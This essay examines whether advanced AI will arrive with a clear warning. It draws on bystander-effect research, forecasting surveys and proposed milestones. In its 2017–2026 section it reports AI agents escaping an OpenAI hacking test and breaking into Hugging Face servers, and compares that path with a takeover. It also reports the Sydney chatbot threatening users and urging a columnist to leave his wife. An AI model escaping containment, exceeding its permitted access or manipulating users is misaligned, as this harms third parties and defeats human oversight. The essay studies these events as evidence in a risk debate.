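If the cost of helping is a fifth of the benefit, each member of a pair has an 80% chance of helping, and there is a 4% chance that nobody does. In a group of five, each has a 33% chance of helping, and the chance that nobody does rises to 13%. Everyone in this model knows that help is needed and hopes that someone else will provide it, so a group can fail to act even when nobody is embarrassed or confused.

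Thomas, De Freitas and colleagues (2016) tested this reasoning in *Recursive Mentalizing and Common Knowledge in the Bystander Effect*. Participants in groups of two or five read about a person who needed help from at least one volunteer. The experimenters varied what each participant knew about the others' knowledge. A participant who believed that only they knew of the need had a strong reason to help. But a participant who knew that someone else was also aware of the need, and that this other person thought nobody else was, could expect the other person to help and so hold back.

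As the experimenters added levels of "he knows that she knows", willingness to help rose and fell, as the theory predicts. When the need was common knowledge, people in larger groups helped less, which is the classic bystander effect.

*The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues, 2014) reports an earlier experiment that found the opposite effect in a different game. Participants could work alone for a guaranteed profit or try to work with a partner for a larger one, which they would get only if the partner made the same choice. More of them tried to work with a partner when the payoffs were common knowledge than when both partners merely knew them.

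Whether Premise 2 holds therefore depends on what people are asked to do. Common knowledge can help with a joint pause, but when each person would rather leave the job to someone else, it can make them less likely to act. If every researcher at a company knows that all the others have seen a worrying result, each may wait for a colleague to report it.

Even a real fire alarm doesn't always make people react. Grace points to a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which a fire alarm is also ringing. A woman alone gets up to investigate, but people surrounded by impassive actors stay where they are. One filmed demonstration is weak evidence about how often this happens, but it does show that people can all hear an alarm and still look to one another to decide how to respond.

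### What people think others think

Pluralistic ignorance can also last for years across whole countries. Surveys can detect it by asking people what they think and what they believe others think.

*Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest such survey on a policy question, with responses from almost 130,000 people in 125 countries. Sixty-nine per cent said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. On average, respondents guessed that only 43% of their compatriots would. The average guess was too low in every country.

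People who say yes in a survey don't have to pay, though, and some of the 69% presumably wouldn't. The guess of 43% might therefore be a fair estimate of how many actually would. To test whether people's beliefs about others affect what they do, researchers need to correct those beliefs and see whether behavior changes.

*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) reports an experiment with married men in Saudi Arabia. Most of them privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. The researchers told a random half of them the true figure. Of the men given the figure, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the others. Several months later, the wives of the men given the figure were also more likely to have applied and interviewed for a job outside the home.

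This is encouraging for anyone who wants to reduce the fear of judgment without waiting for an alarm. Only half of the men received the figure, so it was not common knowledge, but a better estimate of what others thought was enough to change what some of them did. The effect was modest, though, and most of the men who learned the figure still didn't sign up.

Polls about AI usually ask people only for their own opinions, so they cannot reveal pluralistic ignorance. A survey could test for it by asking employees of AI companies whether they would support a pause under stated conditions, and what share of their colleagues they think would. If most said yes but guessed that few others would, publishing the result might partly serve as an alarm. If they guessed correctly, their hesitation would need another explanation, such as disagreement about the danger.

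Such a survey could also turn Yudkowsky's thought experiment about the 50% chance of AGI into a real experiment. Researchers could tell a random half of the respondents how many of their colleagues support a policy, and then check whether that half considers the policy less premature than the other half does.

### From minutes in a room to months in an institution

The students in the waiting room were strangers, had only minutes to react and had no assigned role. AI companies and governments know one another, have more time and have assigned roles, and most of these differences should make them less passive than the students.

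A board has more time to talk than the students in these experiments. Its members can commission a report or ask each other whether they are worried, while a student has to judge from the others' faces. But more time also allows more delay, and board members may have stronger reasons to look composed than students who will never meet again.

People seem more likely to help when they know the other bystanders. In *A Lady in Distress*, Latané and Rodin (1969) had participants hear a woman fall and cry out in the next room. Someone went to help in 70% of pairs of friends but only 40% of pairs of strangers. The 2011 meta-analysis likewise found a weaker bystander effect among people who knew each other. The leaders of rival AI companies know one another, but their relationship is very different from that of the friends in the experiment.

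People can be much more likely to act when they have been given responsibility in advance. In *Crime, Commitment, and the Responsive Bystander* (1975), Thomas Moriarty staged thefts of a radio on a New York beach. When the owner had asked a neighbour to watch his things, 95% of the neighbours tried to stop the thief, compared with 20% when he had only asked for a light. Agreeing to watch his things removed most of the doubt about whose job it was to act. A company can apply the same remedy, at least to diffusion of responsibility, by naming the person who must respond to a dangerous test result.

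The greatest difficulty in applying the smoke experiment to AI companies is that they also have commercial reasons to carry on. A student who reported the smoke risked only a moment's embarrassment and a walk down the corridor, so when he stayed seated, it made sense to look for a psychological cause. The experiments make it plausible that fear of looking foolish slows a company's directors down, but they cannot show how much of the delay that fear explains.

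## Why signs of approaching AI danger may stay disputed

Premise 3 of the no-fire-alarm argument is a forecast that every sign of AGI, short of AGI itself, will stay open to dispute. The reasons for it involve several kinds of dispute that are easy to confuse.

Suppose an AI company reports that one of its models copied itself to an outside server. People may disagree about what happened, since outsiders can't see the logs and a researcher might have told the model to do it. People who accept the report may disagree about what it shows. Some will think AI systems are close to escaping human control, and others will think the company should configure its servers more carefully. People who agree on both points may still disagree about what to do, because they differ over what would be lost in a pause or whether rivals would join it.

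Most of Yudkowsky's reasons concern what a sign shows, and especially how many years away it puts AGI.

### Flight and fission

Yudkowsky argues that most people have little hope of seeing a breakthrough coming, because even those about to achieve it can be badly wrong. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but he ran one in December 1942.

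Both stories have a basis, but they are weaker than they sound. The first comes from a 1908 speech in France in which Wilbur admitted his own mistake. He had made the remark after a disappointing season of glider trials, so it may have expressed his mood more than a considered forecast. That autumn the brothers built a wind tunnel to measure lift, and by the end of 1902 they had a glider they could control and were planning to add an engine, so they could see their success coming about a year ahead.

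The figure for Fermi comes from the recollections of Leo Szilard, a physicist who had applied in 1934 to patent the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. By Szilard's account, Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and when their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if it means we may die of it. That same year, 1939, Szilard wrote a letter, signed by Albert Einstein, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, as Yossi Mekelberg recalls in *AI should be about humans harnessing machines*. Some people therefore acted on signs of the danger more than three years before the first chain reaction, while experts still disagreed.

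Yudkowsky also picked his cases knowing how they ended. People have said "fifty years" about technologies that did take fifty years and about others that never came, but those forecasts are less interesting to retell. To learn how often experts fail to foresee a technology that is about to arrive, one would have to choose the technologies without knowing how the forecasts turned out. Yudkowsky grants that people who called flight decades away were often right. He argues that "I don't see how to do it" feels the same to the person thinking it whether success is fifty years away or two.

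If you roll a twenty-sided die until you get a 1, you should expect to need twenty more rolls, however many you have already made. That is still your best estimate just before the 1 comes up, and it isn't a mistake, because there was no sign to miss. AI is a less extreme case, because researchers can watch abilities improve. But they don't know how many more insights AGI needs, so a breakthrough may leave them almost as unsure as before. Even with the die, you know there is a 51% chance of a 1 within the next 14 rolls, and you can plan for that without any warning.

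A survey led by Katja Grace and published in 2017 gives more direct evidence that AI researchers' forecasts were shaky. In it, 352 researchers estimated when AI would outperform people. Those asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance of this happening within 121 years, while those asked about every *task* gave the same chance within 44 years. The first group had already estimated dates for several particular occupations, which may have pushed its answer later. Even so, a 77-year difference between two such similar questions suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

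### What the leading project knows

The date of a breakthrough depends on what the leading researchers know, not on what the average researcher knows. While Fermi's reactor was running at the University of Chicago, a physicist outside the project could still have thought that nuclear energy was fifty years away.

Yudkowsky thinks researchers also judge the future by how hard their work is today. From informal replies on Twitter, he estimated that one computer science graduate could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier. But companies pay their best researchers to work on what is barely possible, so the work feels hard every year. Anyone who waits for the work to feel easy will probably wait until AGI exists.

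This argument depends partly on secrecy, so disclosure could weaken it. If a developer published its internal results, outsiders would have less reason to dispute whether a reported capability was real, though they might still disagree about what it meant.

Insiders can warn of danger, but outsiders have to decide whether to trust them. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, recently gave a 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade. Fermi called a 10% chance remote, and Mekelberg describes the response to Hubinger's estimate as a mixture of dread and dismissiveness. The science writer Philip Ball contends in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry itself imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. The best-informed people have trouble settling the dispute because they tend to work for, or have just left, the companies whose motives people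 question.

### Impressive feats and easy tasks

Yudkowsky's best reason for expecting the signs to stay disputed is what he calls adverse selection against AI accomplishments. Nobody knows beforehand how much intelligence a task requires. The first impressive tasks that machines manage tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated, so each success is also evidence that the task was easier than it looked. Some people once thought that a computer would need progress towards general intelligence to win the world chess championship. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, which mainly showed that a machine could play superb chess without such progress.

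An example with invented numbers shows why the argument doesn't stop there. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that championship chess requires something like general intelligence. If it does, you give machines a 5% chance of winning this decade, and if narrow techniques are enough, you give them 50%. Then a machine wins. The chance that chess required general intelligence is now

(0.3 × 0.05) / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 4%.

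A colleague who started at 90% and accepts your other two figures ends up at 47%. You have both reasoned correctly from the same event, but you conclude that chess was easy, while your colleague thinks there is a roughly even chance that machines have become far more general.

But the event still led each of you to divide the odds that chess needs general intelligence by ten, and another result might bring your views closer together. So a disputed sign can still be good evidence, as Yudkowsky accepts.

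Looking at how a system works can also help. Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat the best human players at Go, showed more than Deep Blue had, because its designers used fairly general methods. He concluded that existing techniques would go further towards generality than he had expected. But he added that anyone could still argue publicly that Go had just turned out to be easy.

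That reply is harder to defend when one system does many different things. If people list many tasks in advance and a single model completes them all, a sceptic has to claim that those people misjudged the whole list. That is possible, because the same mistake can affect every item. For instance, all the tasks might be short exercises with easily checked answers, unlike most work. But adverse selection explains one surprising success much better than it explains fifty by the same system.

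### Near misses and early alarms

Incidents raise a different problem from achievements, which Gwern describes in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* He argues that an AI system too weak to do harm will look incompetent or even endearing when it tries. His example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened to kill users or report them to the police. People found this funny because Sydney could do neither. Microsoft patched the behaviour, users made memes and songs about it, and later outbursts were no longer news. In Gwern's view, promising to worry once there is a warning shot is circular, because the person making the promise will count an event as a warning shot only if it convinces them.

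He compares this with the *normalization of deviance* that precedes many industrial accidents. Something goes wrong, nothing terrible follows, and people who have reasons to carry on conclude that the danger was exaggerated. When an accident does happen, investigators find a long series of earlier warnings.

However, investigators write those reports only after disasters. When people take a near miss seriously and fix the cause, there may be no accident to investigate, so accident reports make warnings look more futile than they are. Airlines collect reports of near misses and change their procedures without waiting for a fatal accident, because the industry decided in advance that a near miss counts as evidence.

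In *The Lemoine Effect*, another part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also argue that the most easily alarmed person is the first to raise any alarm about AI, and does so too early. In their account, others rightly dismiss the alarm, and people learn to treat the worry as silly before the technology has advanced enough to justify it.

Yudkowsky and Soares named the Lemoine effect after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom people ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. In science fiction, a machine's claim to have feelings is usually a clear line that decent characters respect. In reality, chatbots trained to imitate human writing made the claim early on, when there was little reason to believe it, and developers trained or instructed their models not to make it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same with deception and attempts to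 escape. Since the first cases are feeble and each new one is only slightly worse, no single case clearly marks the time to act.

Their claim covers every alarm about AI, which is more than a handful of examples can support. The effect also depends on people remembering that they dismissed an alarm but forgetting why. Suppose a company dismisses an escape attempt because the model couldn't have run anywhere else. That reason no longer applies once a model can run elsewhere, and a company that wrote it down would know when to reconsider. Writing down the reason might not help with the public, who are more likely to remember that Lemoine was wrong than why.

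A real disaster would be harder to dismiss. In an interview with Liron Shapira, *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Gladstone AI co-founders Jeremie and Edouard Harris describe a scenario in which a rogue AI incident cuts off power to 93 million people for a month and two million die. They expect the American and Chinese leaders would then meet and negotiate. Such an event would leave little doubt that AI had done enormous harm, but experts could still disagree about whether AGI was two years away or twenty. Premise 3 would still hold, but governments might act anyway because they would no longer need to agree on a date.

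### Milestones named in advance

One way to prevent arguments over what an event means is to ask people before it happens. Yudkowsky doubted that this would work. At a conference where most of a panel of eminent AI researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked for the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, one named a robot emptying a dishwasher without breaking the dishes, and another named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a machine can tell what a pronoun refers to.

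Yudkowsky concluded that the panelists had no model behind their confidence about the distant future. That doesn't quite follow, because someone can be unsure which small feats AI will manage in two years and still have good reason to think it won't manage everything in ten. But the panel's silence does suggest that its members had not already agreed on which results would change their minds.

Oren Etzioni, then the chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, proposed some milestones in an MIT Technology Review article in 2020. He called them canaries, after the birds that warned miners of bad air:

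- AI systems that formulate their own learning problems, choosing what to learn and how
- self-driving cars that drive as well as people
- AI doctors that can interview patients, weigh complications and consult colleagues
- limited versions of the Turing test, such as a substantive conversation with Alexa on a rich topic

He excluded victories at games because human engineers had done most of the problem framing. He also excluded the full Turing test, in which a person can't tell the machine from a human, because a machine that passed would already have reached human level.

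Etzioni thought a canary's collapse would mark an inflection point for the field and still leave "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must not do. Until then, he regarded fear of superintelligence as a distraction from problems such as unemployment and discrimination. *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a LessWrong post, largely accepts the canaries as warning signs but rejects the timetable. It argues that if an AI doctor means human-level AI is close, its arrival is a bad time to start work that might take many years. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, partly defends him, noting that developers would have to solve limited versions of AI safety before they could deploy AI doctors or self-driving cars. It remains uncertain whether those solutions would work for AGI.

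So Etzioni and his critic could agree on a milestone and draw opposite conclusions about when to start preparing. Readers of the response also disagreed about the milestones. One pointed out that the language model GPT-2 had raised the best score on Winograd schemas from 63% to 71%, where people score about 92%, and said this showed how surprising progress can be. Another replied that even a human-level score would be much less impressive than passing a Turing test run by an expert, because a narrow, fixed format is easier to game. Chatbots can now hold the substantive conversations Etzioni had in mind, but people still disagree about how near AGI is.

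Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, offered a method for choosing milestones instead of a list. Surveys of experts, they noted, cannot reveal why the experts disagree or what would change their minds. Their method has three steps:

1. Experts list the milestones on the way to some important development.
2. They draw a map with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would make progress on the second possible.
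3. They pick out the milestones with many outgoing arrows, and any bottleneck that blocks the way to something important. These are the canaries.

To illustrate their method, Cremer and Whittlestone drew a map themselves from what 25 experts had told interviewers about the limits of machine learning. They used it to look for canaries, or early warning signs, of AI that could match an average adult at economically relevant tasks. They found three possible canaries: representing the parts of a problem separately so that a system can recombine them, storing and reusing knowledge flexibly, and reasoning about things that cannot be seen, such as another person's intentions.

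They thought a canary would show that many further advances had become more likely, perhaps in quick succession. It would not predict when human-level AI would arrive or serve as a signal to stop. They mainly wanted to use canaries to direct monitoring and public debate while people could still influence the technology. They would rather risk some false alarms than miss something important, and they warned that a good map of milestones might also help researchers reach those milestones sooner.

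It is fairly easy to tell whether cars drive themselves, but a car that drives as well as a human may arrive late in the development of AI. Flexible memory, the other proposed milestone, might arrive much earlier, but researchers could argue for years about whether a system has it and whether it leads to what was predicted. Earlier warnings will often be easier to dispute because more of the path from the milestone to the danger is still guesswork.

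Naming milestones in advance helps because a sceptic who has named a warning sign in writing can't later call it trivial without admitting a change of mind, though that admission would not settle the argument.

### Questions that may be answered too late

Some disputes may last because the evidence that would settle them appears only once the danger has arrived. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, argues in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that several fundamental debates about AI safety will probably stay open until it is too late to change course. He gives a rough estimate of 50% for the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone, and thinks that what people do over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome.

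One such question is whether methods for controlling today's systems will keep working. In the podcast interview *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, Irving says the companies' plans might succeed, but he sees no compelling evidence that they will still work when systems go from human-level to superhuman. Beyond that point, AI models will increasingly supply the feedback that trains their successors. Experiments on weaker systems can make success seem more or less likely, but people could still reasonably dispute whether the results apply to stronger ones. This reason for premise 3 holds even if nothing is kept secret and no one misjudges how hard a task is.

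Even so, Irving thinks AI development should be paused now, and he warns against letting unresolved technical disputes take over urgent discussions. So he accepts much of premise 3 but denies that people must settle what the evidence shows before deciding what to do.

This works only when the disputed estimates fall on the same side of the point at which acting becomes worthwhile. In the earlier example of two developers, where neither gained from the other's pause, a joint pause was worthwhile if the chance of danger was above one in six. Developers who put that chance at 30% and 90% disagree about the danger, but both should want a joint pause. If one says 5% and the other 50%, they can't set their disagreement aside, because it determines whether a joint pause is worthwhile.

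An agreement can set the trigger for a pause in advance, but someone still has to judge whether events have met it. Irving's *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) defends having one company pause first and resume training if others don't follow. He argues that a promise to pause under stated conditions isn't necessarily easier to get than a unilateral pause. Such a promise commits a company to act later on ambiguous evidence, including evidence about what its rivals are likely to do, and companies rarely act on such evidence.

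## Possible alarms from 2017 to 2026

Yudkowsky published his forecast in October 2017, five months after AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked Go player. Several events since then have seemed to some people like the alarm he had ruled out. Testing premise 3 against these events means asking what people came to believe after each one and whether they knew that others had come to believe it too.

### ChatGPT and Sydney

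OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the bank UBS estimated that about 100 million people a month were using it by January. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in spring 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. He told the New York Times that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away.

Surveys by Grace and colleagues show a wider shift. In mid-2022, AI researchers' combined forecast gave even odds that machines would outdo people at every task by 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that in autumn 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the combined forecast of 2,778 researchers gave even odds by 2047. As in the survey published in 2017, researchers asked instead about the automation of every occupation gave a much later date, 2116. The 69-year gap between the two wordings is much larger than the 13-year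 shift between the surveys.

ChatGPT created a kind of common knowledge. Technology companies knew that computers could now hold a conversation, and knew that their competitors knew it too. Google and Microsoft both announced chatbots within ten weeks. The companies acted more or less together, but they all saw a market to win, so they built faster.

Besides threatening users, Microsoft's Sydney chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, in February 2023 that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Roose wrote that he had trouble sleeping afterwards. Microsoft's chief technology officer told him that such conversations were "part of the learning process". The company limited chats to five exchanges, then began raising the limit within days. Anyone who followed the news knew what Sydney had done and knew that others had read about it too. Some were frightened, but they mostly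 saw others laughing, so they had little reason to expect anyone else to act.

### The letter and the statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. No leading developer paused, and Musk announced a new AI company that July.

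People signed or refused to sign the letter for very different reasons. Yudkowsky refused because he thought it asked for too little. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other critics of the industry objected that imagined future dangers distracted from harms AI companies were already causing. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubted that AGI was close, signed and explained in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023) that unreliable systems in wide use were dangerous enough. His signature suggests that people can ask for the same thing without agreeing on timelines, but it also means that readers could not infer from the list of names how near the signatories thought AGI was.

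The Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023 came closer to creating common knowledge of danger. Its single sentence called on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) points out that the signatories included the three most cited living AI scientists, Hinton, Bengio and Ilya Sutskever. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. All the signatories could see who else had signed and knew that the others could see this too.

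They shared a priority but attached no date, probability or action to it. Hinton once suggested a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 20 years, and another time put the existential threat at more than 50%. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the BBC that such fears were "preposterously ridiculous". Governments responded that November, when 28 countries signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England acknowledging that advanced AI might do catastrophic harm, but the companies kept training larger models.

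### An exhausted benchmark

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a mathematics test run by the research institute Epoch AI. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, then solved the last problem that no AI system had previously solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

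The two scores come from slightly different tests, because Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43. The change of test can't explain the rise, because even if errors had made 42% of the old Tier 4 problems unanswerable, a perfect system would have scored 58% on them.

Epoch AI publicly declared the tier exhausted, so the result quickly became common knowledge among people who follow benchmarks. They could still disagree about what it meant, on the usual grounds that problems with definite answers may be easier for machines than the untidy work most people do. Once a model gets everything right, the test also can't measure further progress, which makes the next improvement harder to demonstrate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has raised the exhaustion of benchmarks as a concern, according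 to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. Without being asked to, its AI agents (systems that act on their own to pursue a goal) got out of the test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *Artificial Intelligence: Is “the Man Who Stayed” the Key to Saving the World?* (2026) adds that OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous behaviour to measure the most the models could do.

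Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book of that name, say that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May. They say that OpenAI gave only a partial explanation at the end of July, and that the public learned in August that matters were much worse than the first announcements had implied. For about two months, some of the best evidence of danger may therefore have been available only to people inside OpenAI.

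Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, took the intrusion very seriously. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) say it followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. They say two main steps were missing: the agents did not come to see people as obstacles to overcome, and they had no ambition to take over completely.

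A sceptic would also stress those two missing steps. The agents hacked while trying to do well in a hacking test with their safeguards off. Al Bayan cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that current models lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, though the report came out in February, before the intrusion. Anthropic examined hundreds of millions of conversations with its own models and reported finding nothing as serious.

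Officials responded, but their view of the larger danger is unclear. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026), though a senator might do the same after any large security failure. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating several AI companies, but Axios says that investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion.

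By mid-September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all publicly called for slower development, so everyone in the industry knew what its leaders had said and knew that the others had heard it. People could still dispute whether the leaders meant it. A Reuters explainer in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, lists reasons for doubt. One is that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, suspects leading laboratories of wanting rules that would burden smaller competitors.

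### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. He wrote its 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Two organisations that support Lean and its library of proofs certified the proof as correct the next day after running several independent checkers, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

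Hardly anyone had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected it around 2035 just before the announcement, and in the 2040s as recently as July. Many of them seldom update their forecasts, so he thinks their real expectation was somewhat earlier. Five weeks before the proof, the mathematician Terence Tao had said "maybe 2050". Matt Schwartz had bet at even odds in December 2024 that somebody would prove it by the end of 2026, and he won $200. Yudkowsky had warned in 2017 that if any forecaster could predict such developments correctly, nobody would know to listen to that one and ignore the rest.

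Yudkowsky called the hypothesis "the singular math result that had been named, in advance" as the canary for dangerously advanced AI. He expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything that people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. He compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is not yet weapons-grade but comes from a production line that might reach that level.

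Mowshowitz argues that this sign differs from earlier ones because sceptics can't say that AI merely solved whichever famous problems turned out to be easy. That is a good reply to the adverse-selection argument, but it works only against people who had already accepted the canary, and few had. Neither Oren Etzioni's list of canaries nor Cremer and Whittlestone's included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In the best-known earlier example, which Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* traces to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an AI turns the solar system into computing hardware to prove the hypothesis. Bostrom was illustrating how a harmless goal could lead to disaster, not naming the proof as a warning sign.

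Two days after the announcement, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving", in a statement quoted at length in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He said that models now lack know-how in particular fields, "plumbing and experimentation", rather than intelligence. He also thought that models would soon be able to automate AI research, because it demands much less intellect than the Riemann hypothesis. Musk went further and wrote that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", in a post quoted in Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*.

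LeCun, who has since left Meta, replied to Musk that no car could yet drive itself anywhere, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. He added that robots can't come close to what an eight-year-old does without training. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) records the retorts that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training and that driverless taxis already carry passengers. LeCun's point still counts against Musk, who claimed superintelligence without qualification. It counts much less against Yudkowsky or Wang, since an AI system could speed up AI research without being able to drive.

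Their inference from mathematics to AI research is weaker. Lean checks proofs mechanically, so a model can try an enormous number of arguments and find out which ones work. There is no comparable check for research ideas. The Standard cites a study led from Princeton in which AI agents could do the engineering for research projects but struggled to identify worthwhile scientific ideas. Understanding AI says the proof may be a sign that superintelligence is terrifyingly close, but that AI could also solve the hardest mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

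Mathematicians mostly argued about whether the proof added to their understanding. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects complaints that the proof does not explain why the hypothesis is true, and that Alpöge should have understood it before releasing it. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* reports Tao saying that mathematicians had "learned almost nothing mathematically" from it. It was also unclear how much credit Claude deserved. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University called Alpöge and Claude "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". Alpöge had steered the work towards a promising approach before Claude outpaced him.

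Even the fact of the proof did not reach everybody. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, still called Alpöge's claim unverified when it reported Wang's statement, though the certification had come out the day before Wang wrote. *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026) describes how a claimed refutation by a self-described physics graduate student spread among AI sceptics with large followings, and how its author persisted after the certification. Mathematicians who use Lean had common knowledge of the proof's correctness within about a day, but the wider public didn't even have mutual knowledge of it.

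ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that Wang wrote a second post the day after his statement, saying that leaders of other laboratories had already said much the same. So he knew their stated views, and after his post they knew that he knew. The heads of AI companies therefore seem to have had common knowledge that they all said they thought superintelligence was near, but not that any of them would act. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, observed that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that governments should make it do so. Pachocki called for an industry-wide cap on AI development, and in Congress Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Yassamin Ansari demanded a pause.

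Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that three US government agencies and eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, soon afterwards urged a rapid move to encryption that quantum computers could not break. Their warning followed recent advances in cryptography, though he found the details unclear. Readers learned what to do and could see that the government and rival companies all recommended it. This was structured more like a fire alarm than anything that happened after the Riemann proof, but it concerned encryption, and people could heed it without any view about AGI.

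### How far apart the forecasts are

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May. The median expert put AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. People in or near the AI companies tend to speak of much earlier dates. Jacob Coxon, for instance, resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already" (quoted in Parekh, *AI*, 2026).

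| Who | When in 2026 | What they expect |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May | AGI in 2050, if before 2100 |
| Median superforecaster, same survey | April–May | AGI in 2047, if before 2100 |
| Some AI executives, in The Standard | September | AI that improves itself in three to five years |
| Jacob Coxon, in Parekh | September | Events could be out of control by the end of 2027 |
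| Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, in NDTV | October | Superintelligence could be 12 to 18 months away |
| Paul Christiano, in Christiano and Wiblin | November | AI agents could try to overthrow a government in 2027 |

Part of this disagreement is only apparent. A median is the date by which someone thinks AGI is as likely as not to arrive, whereas Coxon, Turner and Christiano were saying what *could* happen. Somebody with a median of 2050 might still give a 5% chance to 2027, and a 5% chance of losing control of AI next year would be alarming. The definitions also differ. The institute's definition of AGI requires it to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, and an AI system might automate AI research well before it could do that.

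Disagreement remains after these corrections, because someone who sees an even chance of AGI by 2050 can still expect nothing dramatic in the next five years. The survey also predates the Hugging Face intrusion and the Riemann proof, so it can't show how experts reacted to either. The institute thinks recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

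Gary Marcus gave his reasons for doubt in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), which argued that neural networks need enormous amounts of data, cope badly with situations unlike their training examples, and struggle with open-ended reasoning. He has since added that chatbots make things up because they lack a reliable model of the world. In September 2026 he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026). The Riemann proof is hard to reconcile with a strong version of his argument, since no training example contained the answer. It is consistent with a weaker version, in which machines do well wherever something can check their work and remain unreliable elsewhere.

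Al Bayan reports that Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that people in the laboratories grow more afraid the more senior they are. If he is right, Yudkowsky's point about peak knowledge would explain it, because senior staff see results before anyone else. But people who believe AGI is near are also more likely to join such companies and stay long enough to become senior. Outsiders can't tell from the fear alone which explanation is correct.

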